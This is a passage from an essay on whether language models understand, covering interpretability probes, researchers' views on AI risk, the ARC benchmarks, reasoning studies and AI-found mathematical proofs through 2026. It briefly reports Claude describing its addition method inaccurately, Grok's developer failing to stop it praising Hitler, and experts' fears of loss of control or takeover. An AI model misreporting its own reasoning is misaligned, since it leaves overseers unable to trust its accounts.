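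To see whether the model represented the board internally, they then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to identify the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's internal activity. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes of an untrained model.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then let the model continue. In 1,000 cases, they compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 mistakes per case without the intervention and about 0.1 with it. The method even worked for positions that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

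One objection was that the probe itself might be working out the board position from a record of the moves. A simpler probe, which can do little calculating of its own, had been wrong about a fifth of the squares. In 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found that the simple probe worked if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the human terms the researchers had first used. The new description suits the model better because it predicts moves for both players in turn.

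Another criticism has held up better. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an analysis from 2024, found that many parts of the network apply narrow rules to particular squares and patterns. Together these rules give the right board nearly all the time, but they are far from the compact model Mitchell and Krakauer had in mind. An Othello position is also unusually easy to reconstruct because the moves determine it completely, whereas a patient's notes do not determine the illness.

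Later work has found the same mixture in other models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with California, Claude answered Sacramento. The same study found that Claude added numbers by one method but said it had used another. Also in 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it predicted them well. When they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

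### Those who became afraid

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped to make language models possible, has said that two things made him realise how dangerous they were, the first being that they could explain jokes. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he said that explaining why a joke is funny had always been his criterion for real understanding, because "you have to understand quite a lot" to do it. Google's chatbots could do it before OpenAI's. In 2022 one Google model, PaLM, was given a joke about a whale hired to help two "pods" communicate, and explained that the joke depends on "pod" meaning both a group of whales and a group of Google's computer chips. The only evidence that this had always been Hinton's test is his own later statement, but he did accept the result.

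Hinton's second reason for alarm was that digital systems can share what they learn. Developers can run many copies of a network, each reading different data. Each copy calculates changes to its connection strengths, and CEOInterviews quotes Hinton as saying that they then all change by the average. Each of a thousand copies can therefore gain from what all of them have read. People have to explain things to each other in words, because no two brains have the same connections. A network that understood nothing could pool its learning in the same way, so only part of Hinton's alarm came from his belief that the machines understand.

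Geoffrey Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and he left Google that spring. He has not softened his view since then, and Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, reported that he firmly answered yes when asked whether language models understand. At a lecture described in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he guessed that AI systems "will take over".

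Douglas Hofstadter sharply changed his view of chatbots between 2022 and 2023. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was clueless, giving the example that when asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. A year later, in Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he called the view that chatbots' output is inherently meaningless "a misleading and misled opinion".

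Hofstadter's argument began with a program he had written in the 1960s, which built grammatical sentences from random words. The words meant nothing because the program did not choose them to match anything. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had argued that symbols acquire meaning when they consistently track things in the world, and he now thought that chatbots' words often did. The chatbots still made absurd mistakes, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (if *n* is 1, the number is 4). But he reasoned that if there was meaning, there were ideas, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down we were.

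Hofstadter published his criterion in 1979 and kept to it when he thought a machine had begun to meet it, which is the reverse of the AI effect. Bender and Koller would deny that a chatbot's words track anything, but that disagreement is about the machine, not Hofstadter's consistency.

In the same interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said AI terrified him and he thought about it every day. He expected it to eclipse humanity, perhaps in five years and perhaps in twenty, and found it "certainly conceivable" that it would destroy us. He had once been unworried because he thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. But he was already afraid in 2017, when he still denied that AI was intelligent and the danger therefore seemed distant to him. He also distrusted chatbots. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine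 the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities about the world.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, became frightened by the rate of progress without deciding that the models fully understood. In March 2023 he and Edward Hu wrote that large models still reasoned unreliably, and proposed giving them a separate, explicit model of the world. That same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause. He told WNYC Studios that the abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had risen unexpectedly fast, that such systems might soon disrupt democracies, and that further advances could lead to a loss of control. He had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but in 2023 he cut his estimate to between five and twenty years.

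### Those who stayed calm

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closest to inferring from AI's limited understanding that it posed little risk. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that systems trained on language alone were "doomed to a shallow understanding". In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024 he wrote that we would need at least a hint of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying about controlling machines much smarter than us.

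The cat argument depends on current machines being stupid, so it weakens as they improve. LeCun expected machines to surpass people eventually, but he had another reason not to worry. He thought the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, and that engineers need not build it into a machine. This second argument would apply even to a machine that understood everything. But it does not rebut Russell's argument, which did not depend on a wish to dominate.

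In June 2023 LeCun and Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Mitchell did not think that language models had humanlike concepts, but she doubted the threat for a different reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which she called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. Searle found machines harmless because they understand nothing, whereas Mitchell expected a truly intelligent one to be safe partly because it would understand so much. But a system could understand human values without sharing them, just as a confidence trickster understands what a victim cares about.

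The linguist Noam Chomsky had said little about catastrophe from AI. In the New York Times in March 2023, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot explain. They feared that the technology would degrade science and ethics by spreading a false idea of language and knowledge. Chomsky also claimed that language models learn impossible languages, which no human child could pick up, as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it, for example with the words shuffled or with verb endings moved four words later. The models learned real English more easily. Chomsky had suffered a severe stroke in the summer of 2023, and I know of no reply from him.

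Emily Bender also denied that the models understand, and thought talk of extinction was hype that helped companies sell them. She objected instead to harms that had already begun.

| | Sees a serious risk of catastrophe from AI | Does not, or has not said so |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks language models understand, at least in part** | Hinton, Hofstadter (since 2023), Bengio (with reservations) | Agüera y Arcas |
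| **Thinks they do not** | Marcus | LeCun, Melanie Mitchell, Chomsky, Bender |

The people in the table were chosen because they are famous, so it shows that all four combinations are possible but not how common each one is. Agüera y Arcas, who credited chatbots with understanding, co-wrote a 2023 essay, *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*. It argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, and would therefore want to preserve us. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could probably find ways to get resources without us.

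### Marcus and the power of stupid machines

Gary Marcus had mocked GPT-2's blunders and did not think its successors understood the world either. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a post of March 2023, he agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but he drew the opposite conclusion about danger. He wrote that power matters most, that it often comes down to access, and that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes" could destroy the world. He worried about mediocre, unreliable AI that companies were connecting to everything. He warned that criminals could use it for fraud and propaganda, which in the worst case could help start a nuclear war.

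That spring, Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he and Hinton disagreed about whether neural networks understand, but were both "really, deeply worried". He called for an international agency for AI and testified to the US Senate in May. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he wrote that his view of the technology had not changed, but that its rapid deployment alarmed him.

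An obvious objection to his position is that a model too unreliable to run a hospital should also be too unreliable to help someone make a biological weapon. But an attacker can often tolerate failures that a hospital could not. Suppose a program writes code that successfully breaks into a system only once in a hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and five hundred have a chance of more than 99 percent. This reply is strongest for hacking, where an attacker finds out at once which attempt succeeded. It is weaker for a pathogen, because every test takes time, skill and materials.

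Marcus later gave another reason for caution, saying at a summit that people cannot really align language models, that is, make them reliably do what we intend, because these systems lack models of the world (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). Developers can tell them not to harm people, but the systems may do so anyway. In this argument, the danger comes from the lack of understanding, because people cannot rely on a system to avoid harm if it has no firm grasp of what harm is.

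Marcus's estimate of the chance of extinction did change, from vanishingly small in May 2025 to perhaps 3 percent in July. He gave the new figure in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, after Elon Musk's company xAI had failed to stop its chatbot Grok from praising Hitler. He feared what a reckless and powerful person might do with an AI that nobody could control, though he did not think Grok was clever enough to plan world domination. His case shows that a person can grow more worried about AI while still having a low opinion of its intelligence.

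In September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, again told readers not to worry much about extinction, because humans are too resilient and too widely spread. He still saw a real risk of catastrophe from pathogens, wars or attacks on infrastructure, and wanted developers to pause until they could make their systems trustworthy. He wrote that the machines were "too unreliable", rather than too smart. Later that month he argued on television that voluntary rules were not enough, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

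### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The open letter that Bengio and Marcus signed in March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark led. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. As quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), it asked whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also raised a more immediate worry about machine-made propaganda.

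More than 1,800 people had signed the letter by 31 March, but no leading laboratory stopped. The letter cited twelve pieces of research to support its claim that AI poses profound risks, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Margaret Mitchell and Bender, who both co-wrote that paper, criticised the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Tegmark answered that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question, and that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention.

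The 2021 paper's four listed authors also published a joint reply. They wrote that the harms of AI are already here and are caused by the people and companies that build and use it. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data, label machine-made text and images, and answer for what their products do. Their view that the models do not understand did not weaken their support for regulation, but it led them to want rules aimed at companies instead of at imagined "digital minds".

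The letter also cited Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who objected from a position closer to Marcus's. She argued in her research that existing AI could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those risks worse.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a much shorter statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A commenter in the forum thread *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* preferred it to the March letter because one simple sentence could attract a broader coalition. Signing it required no view about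 machine understanding. David Chalmers, who had proposed measuring intelligence only by what a system does, was among the signatories. Taipei Times (2023) noted that Marcus didn't sign.

### The argument that extinction is a distraction

Critics of the second statement thought it confirmed what was wrong with the first. The people warning that AI might kill everyone included the people selling it, and companies would much rather discuss a hypothetical future machine than the ones they already sell. Swoboda and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru's suspicion of people who invest heavily in AI companies and then call AI an existential threat. A 2023 Nature editorial argued that talk of doom makes the technology sound all-powerful, which encourages investment and a race between nations. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion of how to regulate them.

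Those who make this argument think attention is scarce and that the people with the least power lose it. *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, lists policing systems that lead to disproportionate arrests of people of colour, software that marks down women's résumés, and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. It borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for fears of extinction, meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. The denial of understanding adds to the argument, because a machine that has no aims and understands nothing cannot be to blame for a wrongful arrest, and talking as if it could be excuses the police force and the supplier.

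Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for most of the steps. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually dominated policy by playing down risks. Governments also kept making rules about current problems such as deepfakes. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but readers can check most of this evidence.

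The paper grants that some trade-offs are real. A team that spends its time removing prejudice from training data can't spend that time on keeping a future system under control. Marcus, who wants action on both, made a related complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, where he argued that warnings of imminent superintelligence made AI companies more powerful than they deserved to be. That could be true even if nobody stopped caring about present harms. Experiments can test whether people do stop caring. Schneier and Sanders themselves doubted that people had to, writing that a civilisation is surely big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time.

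## Reasoning models and mathematical proofs, 2024 to 2026

In 2020 critics mostly said that language models do not know what words mean. By 2025 many said that the models do not really reason. Tyler Austin Harper made both complaints in The Atlantic that June, writing that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they produce text by statistically guessing the next word instead of thinking.

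The critics' complaint had changed partly because the models now worked differently. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes many pages, before answering. Developers train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums and short programs, and reward the sequences of steps that end in a correct answer. The model learns to try a method, find a mistake and start again. Critics now had to decide whether this was reasoning or only text that resembled it.

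Kelsey Piper replied to Harper in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Piper asked GPT-2, which had learned only to predict text, who was president in 1880. Instead of answering, it continued the question with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Today's chatbots answer the question because developers have trained them further, so Piper called it false to say that they merely guess the next word. A reader objected that further training only changes which next words are probable. The reader is right about the mechanism, since a chatbot still picks one token at a time. But a chess program also picks one move at a time, and it can look many moves ahead before choosing.

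Piper thought the word-guessing account was popular partly because it is reassuring. If it were true, people could dismiss both the industry's promises and the warnings that AI might act against human interests. By Piper's account, Harper kept promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI would soon transform employment, so his reassurance was about jobs rather than catastrophe.

### Chollet's puzzles

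François Chollet's ARC puzzles are the best-known attempt to test for reasoning directly. Chollet argued in 2019 that a high score on a task shows little by itself, because developers can get one with enough practice data or by building in the knowledge that the task needs. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. Two students may both get 90 percent in a Spanish exam, but if one studied for a month and the other for ten years, we would not call them equally good at learning languages.

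Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", followed by a new "before". The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing "after" exactly. In one puzzle, the "before" grids contain green lines on a black background. In the "after" grids, the black squares inside every closed green loop have turned yellow, while those next to a line with a gap are still black. The puzzles need only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and inside versus outside. The organisers keep the test puzzles secret.

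People find the ARC puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the first version's private puzzles. For the second version, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but gets no rules and no goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number that people needed on their first attempt. A program that presses every button until something works will therefore score badly even if it finishes the game.

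The table's figures come from Zeng and colleagues, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 5% | 75.7% for OpenAI's o3 within the cost limit, 87.5% with far more computing (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 3% for o3 | 24.03% for the best competition entry of 2025, 91.25% for the best of 2026 |
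| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.51% | 7.78% in July; 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with fuller memory in September; 81.2% and 100% by December |

When o3 did well on the first version of his ARC benchmark, Chollet said that it could adapt to tasks it had never met, which he had not thought earlier language models could do. He denied that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that o3 would score below 30 percent on the next version, while a clever person would score above 95 percent. It scored about 3 percent. He said he would concede that AGI had arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines.

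That was a fair revision by the four questions for judging one. Chollet had published his definition in advance, kept to it, gave a reason besides the machine's success and said what would come next. (The foundation was less definite a year later. ARC Prize (2025) declared that "refinement is intelligence", meaning the repeated checking and improving of a solution, but added that AGI still needed new ideas.)

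When the third version launched, The Decoder reported his argument that a general intelligence must handle any new task unaided, so a true AGI would eventually solve these games, as ordinary people can. By this reasoning, failing the games is evidence that a system is not an AGI, though solving them doesn't prove that it is one. The leading models failed in spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September GPT-6 Astra was finishing 96 percent of levels in fewer actions than the median person.

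On the same test, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, which keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down, and 99.9 percent in a setup that keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Zeng and colleagues got existing models to about 99 percent on the public games without changing the models. Their software has the model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves.

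When a model plays a game with the help of notes and software, it is hard to say whether the model understands the game or the whole system does. The systems reply to Searle raised the same question, but here engineers can remove the notes and software and measure how much the score drops. Chollet objected to hand-crafted help for particular tasks, and his objection doesn't cover software that works for every game. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an open-source model offline on one graphics card. The model tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of moves, kept files of confirmed and rejected guesses, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

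How Astra played is better evidence of understanding than its score. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into a small set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. That is close to what Mitchell and Krakauer meant by a concept, a compact model of what causes what. But Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, smaller than 2019's GPT-2, that reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for the second version. So a machine can solve many of those puzzles without general intelligence, just as Deep Blue could win at chess without it.

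The foundation plans a fourth version of ARC for early 2027, aimed at an "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones. If ordinary people can still solve the puzzles easily, ARC will still test whether a machine is as capable as they are. Otherwise, it will set a harder standard, and a low score will no longer show that a machine is less capable than an ordinary person.

### Discs and boats

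In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the most quoted evidence that language models do not reason. They made small changes to school arithmetic questions. In one question, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five. Irrelevant remarks like this lowered scores by up to 65 percent.

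In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the researchers could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The solver may move only one disc at a time and may not place a disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

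Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size both scored zero, which the researchers called a collapse. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the complete method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. One model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle, which suggests that it depended on having the more famous puzzle in its training data.

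Alex Lawsen soon posted a reply, with Anthropic's model Claude listed as co-author. Lawsen pointed out that river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. Lawsen also said that long lists of moves hit limits on answer length, and that models could easily write a short program to solve the tower with 15 discs. Lawsen later called the reply partly a joke and admitted mistakes in it, but the point about the river crossings was correct. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the tests using only puzzles with solutions. The models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs, but they still failed on the tower at about eight discs, even when they could work in smaller steps.

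The models did fail at the Tower of Hanoi, but occasional errors could cause a sudden collapse even if the models were still reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the answer. It will solve seven discs, which take 127 moves, about 88 percent of the time, and ten discs about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per move, it would almost never solve ten. Such errors would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, since a model that knows the method can still make mistakes carrying it out. They don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

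Gary Marcus, who asked whether the study was a "knockout blow" for language models, granted that many people also fail with eight discs, but replied that we build computers to do tedious things reliably. That is a good reason not to rely on such a model for anything that takes a thousand correct steps, which is the cautious conclusion he has usually drawn. The failures are much weaker evidence about whether the models reason, because people who lose count halfway through a long sum are reasoning too.

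### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In another study of June 2025, Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues examined whether models can use the concepts they explain. They called a failure to do so "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They argued that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a student who correctly answers a few well-chosen questions about a concept almost certainly understands it. If machines can misunderstand in ways that no person would, correct answers to the same questions are only weak evidence that they understand.

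Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly in 94.2 percent of cases. The researchers then asked them to recognise examples, produce their own, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The "potemkin rate", their measure of failure after a correct definition, was 0.55 for recognising and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. In one case, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

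Functional understanding includes both explaining an idea and applying it, and these models were much better at explaining. The result fits the study of medical questions by Bolla and colleagues, which also found that a model's account of its answer is a poor guide to how it reached that answer. But many people can define a haiku and then miscount the syllables, so the rates would be more informative alongside those of people who had given the same definitions. The models tested also dated from 2024 and early 2025, and most did not write out their reasoning before answering.

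### A question with a five-page answer

In 2026, models began to settle questions that no mathematician had been able to answer. Some are hard even to state, but one can be explained with lists of numbers.

Take endless lists of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) whose squares add up to a finite total. Now take a rule that turns each list into another, for instance by moving every number one place to the right and putting a zero in front:

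(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) → (0, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

The lists that begin with zero form a smaller space inside the whole one. The rule never takes a list out of this space, because a list that begins with zero still begins with zero afterwards. Mathematicians call such a space an invariant subspace. They wanted to know whether every rule of this type has one, apart from the whole space and the list of only zeros. (The rule must respect addition and must not stretch lists without limit, the numbers may be complex, and the smaller space must contain its own boundary.) The answer is yes for finite lists of two or more numbers, but nobody knew the answer for infinite lists. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had found a counterexample in a more general kind of space, posted a purported proof that the answer was also yes for infinite lists.

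On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator on a Hilbert space with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. An internal Claude model found the argument, and the company's researchers checked it and improved the presentation. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the group Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checkable version of the proof, and three separate proof checkers accepted it. The group also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, not the more general Banach spaces for which Enflo had already found a counterexample.

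The shortcuts that undid earlier tests of understanding cannot explain this proof. The Winograd sentences had two possible answers, so a clue in the wording could be enough to pick the right one. Here, correctly guessing that the answer was no would have counted for very little without the construction. Nobody had published the answer, so the model could not have memorised it, and a proof checker rejects fluent nonsense. The model therefore has some functional understanding of mathematics.

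The proof does not affect Searle's argument, because no achievement could. It also does not require the link to speakers' intentions that Bender and Koller considered necessary for meaning, so a machine confined to form should do best in mathematics. The proof is evidence against the newer claim that models do not reason, but much weaker evidence against the older claim that they do not know what words mean. However, in 2020 Bender and Koller gave "Three plus five equals" as an example of a problem that no system trained only on text could solve, so they cannot easily say now that mathematics was never relevant.

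### Hundreds of proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined them a few days later. The model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Complete computer-checked proofs were available for 42 percent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. By 10 October, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

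In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four. djbinder also tested a common argument for playing down the results, that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, single cases that break a rule. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372.

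The most famous result is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, resolved the Riemann hypothesis in November while working with internal Claude models. When a person has steered the work, we can't tell from the proof how much of the understanding was the machine's.

Several mathematicians described their first reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not have been further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Even if the model only recombined what a person had thought of first, recombining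 ideas to solve a new problem is a good part of what mathematicians do, and it is very different from recombining word sequences.

The sceptics did not all respond to the same thing. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician whom Epoch AI introduced as sometimes sceptical and sometimes enthusiastic, had suggested before the summer that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged" for a long time, very strong in places and weak in others. One success in eleven is compatible with that. In September, Marcus still called the machines too unreliable. Faisal reports that in December the ARC Prize team granted that AI could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had stated them formally, and said that this took the same planning, memory and exploration as the team's games. They now think AI falls short at invention. Sauer's description, "deeply creative", contradicts them unless using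 an old trick in a new place doesn't count as a new idea. The team will have to decide whether it does for the fourth version of ARC.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release. In the sentence that attracted most mockery, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", the group complained about the company's conduct without mentioning the machine's understanding. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who quoted the sentence in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), disagreed with the group but was glad that mathematicians were pressing AI companies to behave better, including on the pace of progress and the prevention of a catastrophe. He also wanted to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, because people who grasp the ideas in the 372 papers could use them for new things. He noted that the alternative is to leave understanding and applying the ideas to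 AI as well.

### Guessing

Leading models still state falsehoods with confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and lets them say they do not know. In autumn 2026 it found that leading models differed greatly in how often they guessed when they did not know.

Understanding a subject includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and a model that often guesses does badly by that measure. But models differ so much in how often they guess that guessing can't be an unavoidable result of how language models work. It depends on how developers train them, and some developers have evidently learned to discourage it.

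In mathematics, a proof checker can reject every invalid proof, so even a model that is often wrong can be used to produce flawless results. A hospital has no comparable way to check a diagnosis. If the program from the first example can't determine why the elderly man is confused, it matters a great deal whether it reports that, and its ability to prove theorems doesn't indicate whether it will.

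### The claim in *Nature*

Some academics thought the matter was settled before most of these events. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment published in *Nature* on 2 February 2026 that AI already has human-level general intelligence. The four work across philosophy, linguistics and computer science.

Chen and colleagues argued that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, which we judge in other people from what they do. In their view, it does not require perfection, since people make mistakes, or mastery of everything, since nobody speaks every language. Nor does it require a mind that works like ours or is better than ours. As evidence that models met this standard, they cited a Turing test reported in March 2025, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they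 picked the real people. They also noted that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped mathematicians to prove theorems. Chen and colleagues concluded that intelligence is the best explanation for these results, as it would be if a person had achieved them.

They rejected the objection that the models are just parrots, arguing that a parrot could not solve new problems. They also dismissed the objection that the models have no bodies, because we do not think people less intelligent when they can barely move or speak. They suspected that many experts resist the conclusion because the term AGI is vague and tied up with commercial interests, and because the idea is frightening. Turing had also suggested, in 1950, that people deny machine thought because they fear it.

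Emily Bender objected to the comparison with disabled people. She had earlier criticised a December 2021 blog post in which Agüera y Arcas compared language models to people who are deaf and blind. Bender and Katz (2026) argue in slides that such comparisons dehumanise disabled people by likening them to something plainly not human. Their objection is a reason to make the argument differently, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body.

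The ARC games, which appeared seven weeks after the comment, provided a better reply. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition Chen and colleagues were wrong in March, when the best models scored under 1 percent on games that ordinary people could solve. By September the games no longer supported the objection. Nothing in the comment required the models to be conscious, so people who use "understanding" to mean conscious grasp could accept all its evidence and still deny that the models understood.

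### What the parrot means now

Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who were among those who called language models stochastic parrots in 2021, both restated the claim in 2026, before that summer's mathematical results. Mitchell did so in a March post with a title that surprised some readers, *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). Mitchell applied the phrase to language models, but not to AI systems that also contain a search engine, a memory, a calculator or a proof checker. Mitchell defended the phrase as a guard against treating language models as human. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent model is intelligent, which Mitchell called "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name".

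The newsletter Cybernetic Forests, which had used the phrase, also moved away from it when describing systems of AI agents, preferring the term "stochastic flocks".

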